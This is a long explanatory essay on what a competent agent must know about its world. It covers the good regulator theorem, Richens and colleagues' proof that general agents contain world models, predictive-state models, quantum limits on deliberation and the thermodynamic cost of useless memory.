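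How much this leaves to the observer is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell cite how easily people understand one another and signs that different neural networks form similar internal representations. But people have nearly the same senses and needs, and many of the networks learned from pictures and text that people made. It would be better evidence if agents with different sensors and goals formed similar models of the same environment.

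## What a competent agent must know about its world

Somebody wrote the world models for the courier and the rat. One can also infer what a system must know about its world from how well it performs.

### The good regulator theorem

An early attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator is a system that acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Engineers often modelled a system before designing a regulator for it, but regarded this as optional. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that it is necessary. According to their theorem, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning roughly that the two share a structure. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for survival,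 must learn by forming models of its environment.

Success here means making the outcome predictable, so the best regulator gives the outcome the lowest entropy. Suppose the air outside a greenhouse is at 0, 10 or 20 degrees, each on a third of days, and a heater can add 0, 10 or 20 degrees. If the heater always adds 10, the inside has three equally likely temperatures, an entropy of 1.58 bits. If it adds 20 on cold days, 10 on mild days and nothing on warm days, the inside is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero. The heater's settings then correspond one to one with the outside temperatures.

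Suppose a regulator sometimes does one thing and sometimes another in the same situation. If the two actions lead to different results, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the same one. If they lead to the same result, always choosing the same one would be simpler. So the best and simplest regulator always responds to a given situation in the same way.

This is much less than the title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and that calling such a policy a model is a matter of interpretation. The policy may even be constant. If the greenhouse were so well insulated that the weather made no difference inside, the best and simplest regulator would leave the heater off every day, and by the theorem's standard that policy would be a model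 of the weather. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a greenhouse that is always freezing is as predictable as one that is always warm.

Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021. In his version, the regulator receives some information about the system and stores a summary of it before learning which outcome it has to control. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that lets it do well on all of them must preserve the probabilities of the system's states, given what the regulator has observed. Suppose a gardener looks at the morning sky, writes herself a note, and finds out in the afternoon which of many plants she has to look after. If the plant could only be a tomato, "frost likely" might be enough. Her note has to come closer to a full forecast as the number of possible plants grows.

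An agent needs a world model because its tasks vary. If it always faced the same task, it could store the right response and forget why it was right.

### Brooks and the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarize it, Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of sensing and acting without explicit representation of the world. For example, someone filling a bath can watch the water and turn off the tap without calculating when the bath will be full.

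The proposal is attractive because accurate models are hard to learn and an agent that plans with a model can do no better than the model allows. It has also had some success. Richens and colleagues point to systems that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model. They also cite growing evidence that such systems learn implicit models and that some of these systems plan.

An agent can look at the world instead of predicting it only if it can look before it has to commit itself, as the just-in-time planner could in the maze. Richens and colleagues consider tasks that require the agent to commit itself at the first move. They prove that if an agent is good at enough of these tasks, its policy must contain an accurate model of the world.

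### What the theorem assumes

The world in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there. The agent may have to do this now, at the next step or at any time in the future. More complex goals combine these into a sequence with a fixed order, or let the agent choose between several such sequences. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

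An agent is a policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would reach a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 reaches it at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

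Let *P* be the true value of one of the transition probabilities. The theorem states that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

$$\bigl|\hat P-P\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Abel and colleagues bounded how much an agent can lose by using a coarse model. This result instead bounds how coarse the model in an agent's policy can be, given how well the agent performs.

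### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Imagine a robot in a workshop with a sticky drawer that opens on 30% of pulls and then slides shut again. Someone who doesn't know this figure, but can set the robot goals, tells it to press either a red or a green button before it has pulled the drawer at all, and then to pull the drawer five times. If the robot pressed red, it succeeds if the drawer opens at most *k* times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the drawer opens more than *k* times.

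| *k* | Red: opens at most *k* times | Green: opens more than *k* times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 83% | Green |
| 1 | 53% | 47% | Red |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | Red |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | Red |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from green to red at *k* = 1, the median number of openings in five pulls. The questioner divides this by the number of pulls and estimates the probability at 1/5 = 0.2. With fifty pulls, the switch comes at 15 and the estimate is 0.3, the true value.

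An imperfect robot may switch at slightly the wrong point. With a failure rate of 0.2, it could still press green at *k* = 1, because 47% is more than four-fifths of 53%. It could not do so at *k* = 2, so the estimate is either 0.2 or 0.4.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. If the robot switches at *k*\*, the chance of getting *k*\* or more openings must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or pressing green just before the switch would have broken the limit on its failure rate. By a standard inequality of Chebyshev's, the chance of a result *t* or more standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + *t*²). So *k*\* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations above the average, and the same argument works below it. The standard deviation over *m* pulls is √(*mP*(1 − *P*)), and dividing by *m* turns the error in the count into an error in the probability. Each pull uses two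 sub-goals (getting to the drawer and pulling it, then the result) and the button uses one, so *m* pulls make a goal of depth 2*m* + 1.

Some values of the bound are:

| True probability | Depth | Pulls | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 50 | 0 | 0.014 |

Surprisingly, the agent in the third row, which achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 101, reveals as much about the drawer as a perfect agent at depth 11. For any failure rate below 1, the possible error shrinks toward zero as the goals get deeper. An agent that maintains a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate therefore needs increasingly accurate knowledge of its world as its goals get deeper, even if it often fails.

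### Rare events

In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. Suppose the drawer catches the robot's gripper once in a hundred pulls. The chance of no catches in fifty pulls is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so a perfect robot choosing between "at most zero catches" and "more than zero" picks the first, as it would if the drawer could never catch its gripper. Its choices on these questions are the same for every catch probability from zero up to about 0.0138. The questioner would need goals of depth 19,801 to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the true probability.

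Richens and colleagues infer that an agent with limited foresight or some failures needs only a sparse model, which covers common transitions and leaves out some rare ones. Such a model is coarse, and its level of detail depends on how far ahead the agent's goals reach and how often it succeeds. But the theorem measures success by how often the agent reaches its goals, with no extra weight for disasters. If a rare outcome lowers utility by 1,000 units, an error of 0.014 in its probability changes the expected utility of an action by 14 units. An agent could be highly competent by the theorem's standard while ignoring a rare event that would ruin it.

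Even exact transition probabilities leave out some knowledge of causes. Suppose a warning lamp and a lock always change at the same step. The robot can reach any goal in the workshop without knowing whether the lamp triggers the lock or the lock triggers the lamp. It needs to know this only if someone might tamper with one of them. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. An agent therefore needs more knowledge to cope with changes to the world than to pursue new goals in a world that stays the same.

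### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem's bound is useless for goals of depth 1. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues looked separately at what they call myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state. They proved that even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is equally good in that world, so a perfect agent could make any set of choices. Any choices an observer sees could therefore have come from such a world, where the probability in question could be anything from 0 to 1.

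A myopic agent must still know how its actions rank for each goal. If its goal is an open drawer at the next step, it must know that pulling works at least as well as pushing, but it does not need to know how likely either is to work. Those likelihoods matter when a goal requires the agent to compare two different uncertain prospects, as in the button example.

At the other extreme, an agent that is good at every goal can't leave much out of its model. The courier could ignore the colours of cars because none of his errands depended on them. Someone who might have to wait for two red cars in a row, or for three blue ones, would need to know how common each colour is. The range of an agent's goals strongly affects how much detail its model needs. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it couldn't be good at every goal about the whole of that world, only at every goal about some simplified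 part of it.

### Extracting models from trained agents

To try the procedure out, Richens and colleagues generated random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount of training. Instead of counting openings, they used a simpler form of question, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

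| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Each of these agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still worked reasonably well. Agents that could handle deeper goals with a low average failure rate gave better estimates, and the error fell with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem.

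But increasing the depth from 100 to 600 hardly helped, probably because the remaining errors were in what the agents had learned, which more questioning cannot correct.

A more basic limit is that every agent in the experiment had an explicit world model, which it built from its training data and used to make its choices. The questioner had no access to the model, so recovering it from behaviour was a real test of the procedure. But everyone knew beforehand that there was a model to recover, so the experiment provides no evidence about the systems Brooks's proposal concerns, which nobody designed to have a world model.

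### Random choices and hidden states

The workshop robot always pressed the same button for the same question and always knew where it was. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that knows nothing can choose between the buttons at random and succeed half the time on every question, because one option or the other always comes true. No agent can do better than succeed every time, so the random agent's failure rate on these questions is never above one half, and its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. With a failure rate of 0.2, the agent has to favour the better button whenever that button's chance of success is above 62.5%. The questioner looks for the point where the agent's preference changes, which in practice would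 mean asking each question many times.

The trade-off is a larger error bound. At depth 101, with a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.13, compared with the original bound of 0.08 for an agent that never randomizes.

The extension to hidden states is stranger. A blind robot still has to know how often the drawer opens in order to choose the right button. But once it has pressed the button, it can act at random forever, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually have pulled the drawer fifty times. It may reach its goal without detecting it. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, and suggests that the result might not hold for agents that lose something by taking longer. If the goals concerned what the robot observes instead of the true state of the workshop, a perfect agent would not always need to know the underlying world. It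 is an open question which probabilities an observer could then recover.

The blind robot also shows how much the theorem relies on the assumption of competence. The theorem proves only that a robot that didn't know how often the drawer opens would press the wrong button too often to count as competent. It doesn't explain how a blind robot could have learned that frequency.

Cifuentes also simplified the questions. "At most 15 openings in 50 pulls" covers a huge number of sequences, and the two buttons together cover all 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, about a million billion. His version offers only two sequences, such as 15 openings in a row or 50 failures in a row. With the drawer from the example, a perfect robot prefers 14 openings in a row to 50 failures, but prefers the 50 failures to 15 openings. Those two answers place the probability between 0.292 and 0.302, and the error shrinks faster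 with depth than in the original theorem.

These goals are easy to state, but the chance of achieving any of the three is below one in twenty million. An agent would succeed too rarely for its success rate to show whether it meets the theorem's standard. An evaluator would have to know the probabilities already and check the agent's first moves against them.

### Does the agent plan with the model?

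Richens and colleagues say that they prove a model exists in the policy, but do not show what the agent uses it for. Containing a model is very different from using it to plan. The world in their experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With fifty questions about each combination, a designer who knows all the probabilities could write down the right first move for every question in a table of 100,000 entries. Another 400 entries would list which way to go from any state to any other. A robot that looked up its moves in these tables would answer every question perfectly, and an observer could recover the probabilities from its choices.

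The designer of such a robot used a world model to fill in the table, and the robot has only the results. It does not predict anything, so it has no world model in the sense used here, although its policy contains the same information as one.

The table covers only the questions that the proof needs. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially with *n*, so no physical object could hold a table for all of them even at a depth of a few dozen. An agent that was good at all those goals would have to work out its answers from something smaller, and 2,000 transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a good practical reason to think a general agent calculates with a model, but it isn't a proof, because rules of thumb might do nearly as well. It also doesn't apply to agents that are good at only a few kinds of task.

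To find out whether a system uses its model, researchers have to look inside it. One method is to alter the part of a neural network that seems to represent some fact about the world and see whether the network then behaves as though that fact had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circularity, because expecting sensible behaviour after such an alteration is close to assuming that the network has a causal model. They concede that their own method has the opposite weakness. An agent that has an excellent model but plans badly may fail the test of competence, and an observer who relies on its choices will underestimate what it knows.

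Savage also derived probabilities from choices. His theorem applies to anyone whose preferences are consistent, so the probabilities describe that person's beliefs, however mistaken they are. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds, not that its preferences are consistent. If they assume only that the agent does well by the standard of its own model, their procedure returns that model, even if it is wrong. But this assumption presupposes that the agent has a model, which was the question at issue.

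Part of Brooks's claim is consistent with the theorem. The theorem does not show that a competent system needs explicit representations, since the information may be spread through its wiring. It also does not apply to a system that has a narrow set of tasks or can try things out before it commits itself. If the robot could pull the drawer a few dozen times before choosing a button, it could start out knowing nothing about the drawer. The theorem does rule out a system that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks on the first attempt and whose policy contains no information about how its world works.

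### Predictive states

Most agents do not face every possible goal. They behave in settled ways and meet only the situations this behavior leads to, so a smaller model might be enough. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) work out exactly how much smaller it can be. They use computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction that Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* also applies to Conant and Ashby's paper.

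The theory starts from histories, which are records of past actions and observations, and doesn't require a list of hidden states. Two histories belong to the same predictive state if, for every possible sequence of future actions, they give the same probabilities for future observations. This grouping coarse-grains the past without losing any information useful for prediction. No coarser grouping can do this, because merging two predictive states would make some prediction wrong.

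If an agent will only ever carry out some sequences of future actions, one can compare histories on those alone instead of on "every possible sequence of future actions." Baltieri and colleagues call the result a support-restricted model. In this model, histories count as the same if they differ only in what would happen under action sequences the agent never carries out.

### Hold or reset

Their example is a hidden switch that is either on or off. An agent can reset the switch, which turns it on or off with equal probability, or hold it, which leaves it unchanged. After each action the agent sees a reading, "on" or "off", which is wrong with a fixed probability, say 0.2.

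After a reset followed by the reading "on", the chance that the switch is on is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the agent holds, each further "on" multiplies the odds by 4 and each "off" divides them by 4. When the chance that the switch is on is *p*, the chance that the next reading after a hold is "on" is

$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.2+0.6\,p$$

A run of "on" readings therefore leads to these predictions:

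| "On" readings in a row since the reset | Chance that the switch is on | Chance that the next reading is "on" if the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.798 |

The values in the last column keep rising toward 0.8 but never reach it. Each longer run gives a slightly different prediction, so each is a separate predictive state. The full model of this two-state switch therefore has infinitely many predictive states.

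Baltieri and colleagues then connect the switch to a simple controller. It resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is "on", it holds once more. Then it starts again with a reset. Only five situations can arise:

| Situation | Next action | Chance that the switch is on now | Chance that the next reading is "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to start again | Reset | Irrelevant | 0.5 |
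| Reading after the reset was "on" | Hold | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Reading after the reset was "off" | Hold | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| "On" after the reset, "on" after the hold | Hold | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| "Off" after the reset, "on" after the hold | Hold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the controller is about to put the switch on or off at random, so its present position has no effect on anything later. In the last row, the two readings cancel out. The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so evidence about the switch never builds up any further, and these five states are enough to predict everything the controller and the switch will do together. The restricted model of the switch has the same five states and a sixth for failure. Any action the controller would not take leads to the sixth state, and there is no way out of it.

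Baltieri and colleagues prove that this relation is general. Anyone who has the smallest exact model of an agent and its world acting together can derive the restricted model of the world from it. The restricted model has at most one more state than this joint model, which represents failure. Nothing similar holds for the full model, which may be infinite even when the joint model is small.

An agent could keep track of the infinitely many predictive states with a single number, the count of "on" readings since the last reset minus the count of "off" readings. That number can grow without limit, so no finite memory can always store it, but an agent that tolerates small errors could stop counting at four. Its prediction for the next reading would then be wrong by less than 0.003. Its predictions would be badly wrong only on the rare occasions when a long run of "off" readings followed a long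 run of "on" readings.

The five-state model has a more serious defect for an agent that plans. In each situation, only one action leads anywhere other than failure. The model predicts perfectly what the controller will see next, but planning consists of comparing actions, and the model gives no second action to compare with the first. Anyone who builds a model from records of a system's behavior faces the same danger, since the model may be small and accurate because it describes the world and the system's habits together. A designer could not use the five-state model to find out whether the controller would do better with a third hold, because the model does not predict the reading that would follow.

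## Physical requirements for modelling and deliberation

To compare two actions, an agent has to predict both results from the same starting information, so it uses that information at least twice. Anyone with a notebook or a computer can do this easily. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue that a purely quantum system can't do it and therefore can't be an agent.

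### Deliberation as copying

Adlam and colleagues say that an agent must be able to do three things:

- build a world model that includes its own place in the world
- use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions
- reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility

They don't require it to succeed on every occasion.

On this account, someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus makes a copy of her world model for each option. She imagines herself walking in one copy and riding in the other, then compares the results.

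Adlam and colleagues use "copy" broadly. If a computer reads a stored figure for California's population three times, to estimate the state's energy use, banana consumption and greenhouse gas emissions, they count that as making three copies. People hardly notice such copying, because reading ordinary information leaves it intact.

### The no-cloning theorem

A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, is a quantum system with two states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, that a single test can tell apart with certainty. It can also be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The test then gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it changes the qubit to match the result, so no later test can reveal what α and β were.

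A set of states that one test can distinguish is called a basis, and a qubit has many bases. The equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩ gives a random result in the test above, but a different test identifies it with certainty.

Suppose a machine copies both |0⟩ and |1⟩, turning them into |00⟩ and |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, which means that their effect on |0⟩ and |1⟩ fixes their effect on every superposition. The machine must therefore do this:

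$$\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle\;\to\;\alpha|00\rangle+\beta|11\rangle$$

Two true copies would be in the state

$$(\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle)(\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle)=\alpha^2|00\rangle+\alpha\beta|01\rangle+\alpha\beta|10\rangle+\beta^2|11\rangle$$

These agree only if α or β is zero. For an equal superposition, two true copies would give different results in half the tests, whereas the machine's two outputs always give the same result. The outputs are entangled, meaning neither has a definite state of its own.

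The no-cloning theorem states that no operation can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. But if someone knows in advance which basis the state belongs to, a machine built for that basis will copy it perfectly.

### Modelling and comparing without copies

Adlam and colleagues call a system "purely quantum" if its superpositions remain undisturbed and no basis is special. They mostly assume that its environment is like this too. Such a system can't copy the state of something in its environment. It could swap that state into its own memory, but this removes the state from the environment, so predictions about it are useless for acting on what remains. Swapping helps only if the environment happens to contain other things in the same state.

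Suppose that it does, and the agent has one such state in memory and two actions to consider. Simulating the first action uses up the state. The agent can recover the state by undoing the simulation, but that erases the result. It could also simulate both actions at once, in superposition. If the actions lead to states *x* and *y*, this produces an equal superposition of *x* and *y*, with nothing to indicate which action led to which state.

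Imperfect copying is possible. Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, the probability that it passes a test for being in the original state. The best machine that treats all states alike turns one qubit into *M* copies with fidelity

$$F=\frac{2M+1}{3M}$$

This is 0.83 for two copies, 0.78 for three and 0.70 for ten, and it approaches 2/3 as *M* grows. A qubit in a random state would average 1/2. Adlam and colleagues conclude that approximate copies are not good enough, since an agent's models get worse the more actions it considers.

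That conclusion is less certain than the theorem. Fidelity measures how well a copy matches the original in every respect, but a coarse model can be wrong in many respects and still rank the actions correctly.

### Choosing the best action

Adlam and colleagues then argue that the agent can't choose reliably even with as many perfect copies as it wants. In one of their examples, the agent wants to put a qubit into |0⟩ and can either leave it alone or flip it, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. It has three qubits in the same unknown state. It leaves the first alone, flips the second, and uses these two to control what happens to the third, without any measurement.

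Suppose the unknown state would give 0 in three tests out of four. Leaving it alone then succeeds with probability 0.75 and flipping it with probability 0.25. The circuit behaves as follows:

| First qubit (left alone) | Second qubit (flipped) | Weight | Action on the third qubit | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9/16 | Leave alone | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | Flip | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 3/16 | Equal superposition of both | 0.5 |
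| 1 | 1 | 3/16 | Equal superposition of both | 0.5 |

The overall chance of success is 0.625, lower than if the agent had left the third qubit alone. Linearity is again the cause, because the designer's choice of what the circuit does in the two clear cases determines what it does in every superposition of them. The agent performs a blend of the two actions, and the third qubit becomes entangled with the others. Adlam and colleagues prove that no circuit of this kind always applies the better action.

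They tried four circuits on 26 states spread evenly over the possibilities. The average fidelity was around 2/3, and it was about the same when the circuits used approximate copies of a single qubit instead of perfect ones. (The approximate copies are entangled, so Adlam and colleagues do not count them as separate world models.)

The proof rules out a perfect chooser but still allows a very good one. An agent can leave many copies alone and use a reversible circuit to determine whether more of them are in state 0 or state 1. It then leaves the last qubit alone if the majority is 0 and flips it otherwise. In the example, its chance of success is 0.625 with one copy in the count, 0.672 with three and 0.748 with 25, and the best possible is 0.75. The count is unreliable only when the two actions are almost equally good, so a mistake lowers the chance of success only slightly.

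If copies are unlimited, linearity is a much weaker obstacle than no-cloning. Adlam and colleagues think better circuits may exist and call the question open. They could reply, though, that a counter large enough to do this well would start to behave like a classical record.

### How a quantum universe contains agents

The argument rules out agents only where no basis is special. In everyday surroundings, a process called decoherence makes one basis special, so the argument does not rule out human agents, even though people are made of quantum particles.

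Suppose a speck of dust is in a superposition of two places. Light bounces off it differently in each place, so every photon carries away some information about where it is. If each photon reduces the interference between the two places to 90% of what it was, about half a percent remains after 50 photons. Anyone can then learn the dust's position from a few of the many photons that carry this information, without disturbing the dust. But the information that the dust was in a superposition is spread over the dust and all the photons together, and recovering it would require reversing the whole process.

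For large objects, the basis that survives decoherence is usually coarse-grained position. Records in that basis last, and they are easy to copy because everything nearby shares the basis. An agent can build a world model from such records and copy the model repeatedly. Much of the detail in the quantum state is already inaccessible before the agent simplifies anything.

Ghose (2026), in *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?*, adds that evolution has the same requirement, because genes have to be stable records that organisms can copy. He also notes that decoherence selects a basis but not a single outcome. On the Everett or "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome happens, each in its own branch. Adlam and colleagues accept that such branches contain agents, because each has decohered records.

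Decoherence may not be necessary inside the agent. If a coherent circuit receives only inputs in a known basis, it can copy them and choose the best action every time. A quantum computer can do this, but it relies on people and ordinary electronics to supply inputs in the right basis. By contrast, an ordinary person can't copy an unknown qubit, and Adlam and colleagues say their results also challenge the combination of person and qubit. The obstacle is therefore the lack of a shared basis between the agent and its environment, more than quantum behaviour itself.

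### Do the conditions demand too much?

The Quantum Insider's *New Research Shows Decision-Making Needs Both Quantum and Classical Worlds* (2025) noted that the paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Published criticism is scarce. In Ziua News' *Poate conștiința să fie cuantică?* (2026), Sally Shrapnel of the University of Queensland objects that the argument treats quantum states as real. She suggests that a quantum account of agency could be less restrictive if the states only reflect what someone knows. An agent might also interact continuously with its environment and settle on a decision without comparing separate world models.

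Reinterpreting quantum states does not remove the no-cloning theorem, which follows from the mathematics that all the standard interpretations share. Shrapnel's other suggestion, that deliberation might not require separate copies, is stronger. The just-in-time planner in the maze, for instance, imagined one route at a time, but it still looked at the same maze repeatedly, which is copying in the broad sense. An agent that reached a decision without reusing any information would be following a policy rather than planning.

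Adlam and colleagues say that a purely quantum system could have a policy, meaning a fixed rule that turns each input into an action. Applying the rule takes only one calculation, so it needs no copies. But they argue that such a rule would often fail in unfamiliar situations, where it could only extrapolate from the cases it covers. Like Cifuentes, they also argue that a lookup table for a complex environment would be too large. That argument doesn't settle whether rules of thumb would be enough.

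The requirement to pick the best action is harder to defend. Simon's chooser stops at the first satisfactory option, and Bratman's planner knowingly passes up better ones. Both could probably still meet the requirement as written, since it requires only that an agent be able to pick the best action. But the case against quantum agents depends on counting a blend of actions that does better than chance as a failure to choose. Adlam and colleagues concede that such a blend may be adequate for some decision processes, and they do not claim that theirs is the only concept of agency.

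They also use the argument against quantum theories of mind, such as Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory that consciousness arises in tiny tubes inside neurons. If deliberation happens there in a known basis, an ordinary classical process would apparently work just as well, and if the basis is unknown, the brain can't copy its world model. Shrapnel answers that no existing quantum theory of mind is as strictly quantum as the agent in the argument. She seems to be right about Penrose and Hameroff, because their theory includes collapses, which the argument excludes.

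### The heat produced by useless memory

Stable records make planning possible, but holding them can waste energy. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) studies a physical system whose state *s* responds to a changing signal *x* from its environment. At each step, a change in the signal does work on the system, which then adjusts while exchanging heat with surroundings at temperature *T*.

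*I*_mem is the information the system's present state carries about the present signal, and *I*_pred is the information the same state carries about the next signal. Still and colleagues call the difference, *I*_mem − *I*_pred, "useless nostalgia".

The physical free energy of a system is the part of its energy that could still do work. Here it equals the average energy minus *k*_B*T* times the uncertainty about the system's state given the signal, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. When the signal changes, the system has not yet moved, so all the work goes into its energy. But its state matches the new signal less well than the old one, so the uncertainty rises and some of the work is lost:

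$$\langle W_{\text{lost}}\rangle=k_BT\,\bigl[H(s_t\mid x_{t+1})-H(s_t\mid x_t)\bigr]=k_BT\,(I_{\text{mem}}-I_{\text{pred}})$$

The system usually loses more as it adjusts. Adding up all the steps therefore gives a minimum for the total loss:

$$I_{\text{mem}}-I_{\text{pred}}\;\le\;\frac{\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle}{k_BT}$$

These formulas measure information in natural units. One bit is ln 2 natural units, so each useless bit requires at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of energy, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 27 °C.

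Suppose a tiny device registers the weather and the colour of the latest passing car once an hour. Wet and dry hours are equally common, and the weather stays the same from one hour to the next with probability 0.9. Cars are red or blue at random.

| What the device records | Memory (bits) | Predictive (bits) | Useless (bits) | Minimum loss per hour (10⁻²¹ J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and colour | 2 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 4.2 |
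| Weather | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| Weather, wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the colour saves energy without making the predictions worse. Blurring the record of the weather saves more energy but makes the predictions worse. A device that remembers nothing uses the least energy. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) concludes that any sufficiently efficient system has to contain a compressed, predictive representation of its environment, but this follows only if the system needs a memory for some other reason. Still and colleagues do make that assumption, and they recommend maximizing prediction for a given amount of memory, which is the aim of the information bottleneck method.

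The bound gives an agent no reason to forget something predictable but irrelevant. If the cars' colours followed a fixed pattern, the bound would not require the device to waste any energy recording them, even if its owner cared only about rain. The agents in Genewein and colleagues' simulations dropped distinctions that did not improve their actions, whereas under this bound only distinctions that fail to predict the signal are wasteful.

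A planner may also need information that is useless for predicting the next step. If each day's weather repeated that of two days earlier and was unrelated to the day before, a record of today's weather would not help predict tomorrow's weather, but it would predict the weather the day after. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) gives a related bound for machines that generate a pattern. The minimum heat dissipated by such a machine comes from erasing remembered information about the past that never shows up in the pattern's future.

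Still and colleagues also assume that the system does not influence the signal. That is reasonable for a courier watching the weather, but an agent's actions usually change what it observes next, so the inequality does not apply directly to most planning.

### How close real systems come

Still and colleagues cite two molecular motors, F₁-ATPase and myosin V, as evidence that efficiency matters in biology. The largest torque or force these motors can work against is near the maximum that their fuel allows. This shows how well they turn chemical energy into movement, but it doesn't measure how much useless information they hold.

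Breaking down one molecule of ATP releases about 20 *k*_B*T*, the minimum energy required for about 29 useless bits. For a machine fuelled by a few ATP molecules, useless memory could use a noticeable share of the available energy.

The minimum energy loss from storing useless information is almost certainly negligible for brains and computers. If a human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, a generous estimate, and each stores a new useless bit a thousand times a second, the minimum loss is about 3 milliwatts, compared with the roughly 20 watts the brain uses. A laptop that refilled 16 gigabytes of memory with useless data a billion times a second would lose at least 0.4 watts. Real brains and computers use far more energy than this to send signals and keep their parts running, so the minimum loss can't explain why people use models as coarse as they do.

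### Limits on memory, computation and bandwidth

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, starts from more restrictive limits. Any physical agent has finite memory, processes information at a finite rate, and receives it through a channel of finite capacity. An agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it, and Li argues that these limits force the agent to treat some different situations as the same. For example, a channel that carries 10 bits a second lets an agent distinguish at most 32 situations in half a second, however large its memory is.

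Li adds that an agent could not learn from raw observations even if it could store them, because they would never repeat. If there are *N* equally likely observations and an agent makes *T* of them, the chance that any two are the same is roughly

$$1-e^{-T^2/(2N)}$$

A camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images. If all were equally likely, an agent that saw ten images a second for 80 years would have about a one in four billion chance of ever seeing the same image twice. If it sorted the images into a million equally common groups, it would see each group about 25,000 times and could learn what tends to follow it. Real images are far from equally likely, and a camera facing a wall will see the same thing all day. But an agent that treats similar images alike is already grouping them, so the argument for grouping still holds.

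Li also claims that limited energy forces an agent to represent the world in discrete symbols, and that language and logic follow from physics. This is much less convincing. The argument starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit releases at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of heat. Li turns this into a limit, called the Semantic Constant, on how complex the rules for an agent's changes of state can be. Li describes this limit as proved in the abstract but introduces it as a postulate in the main text.

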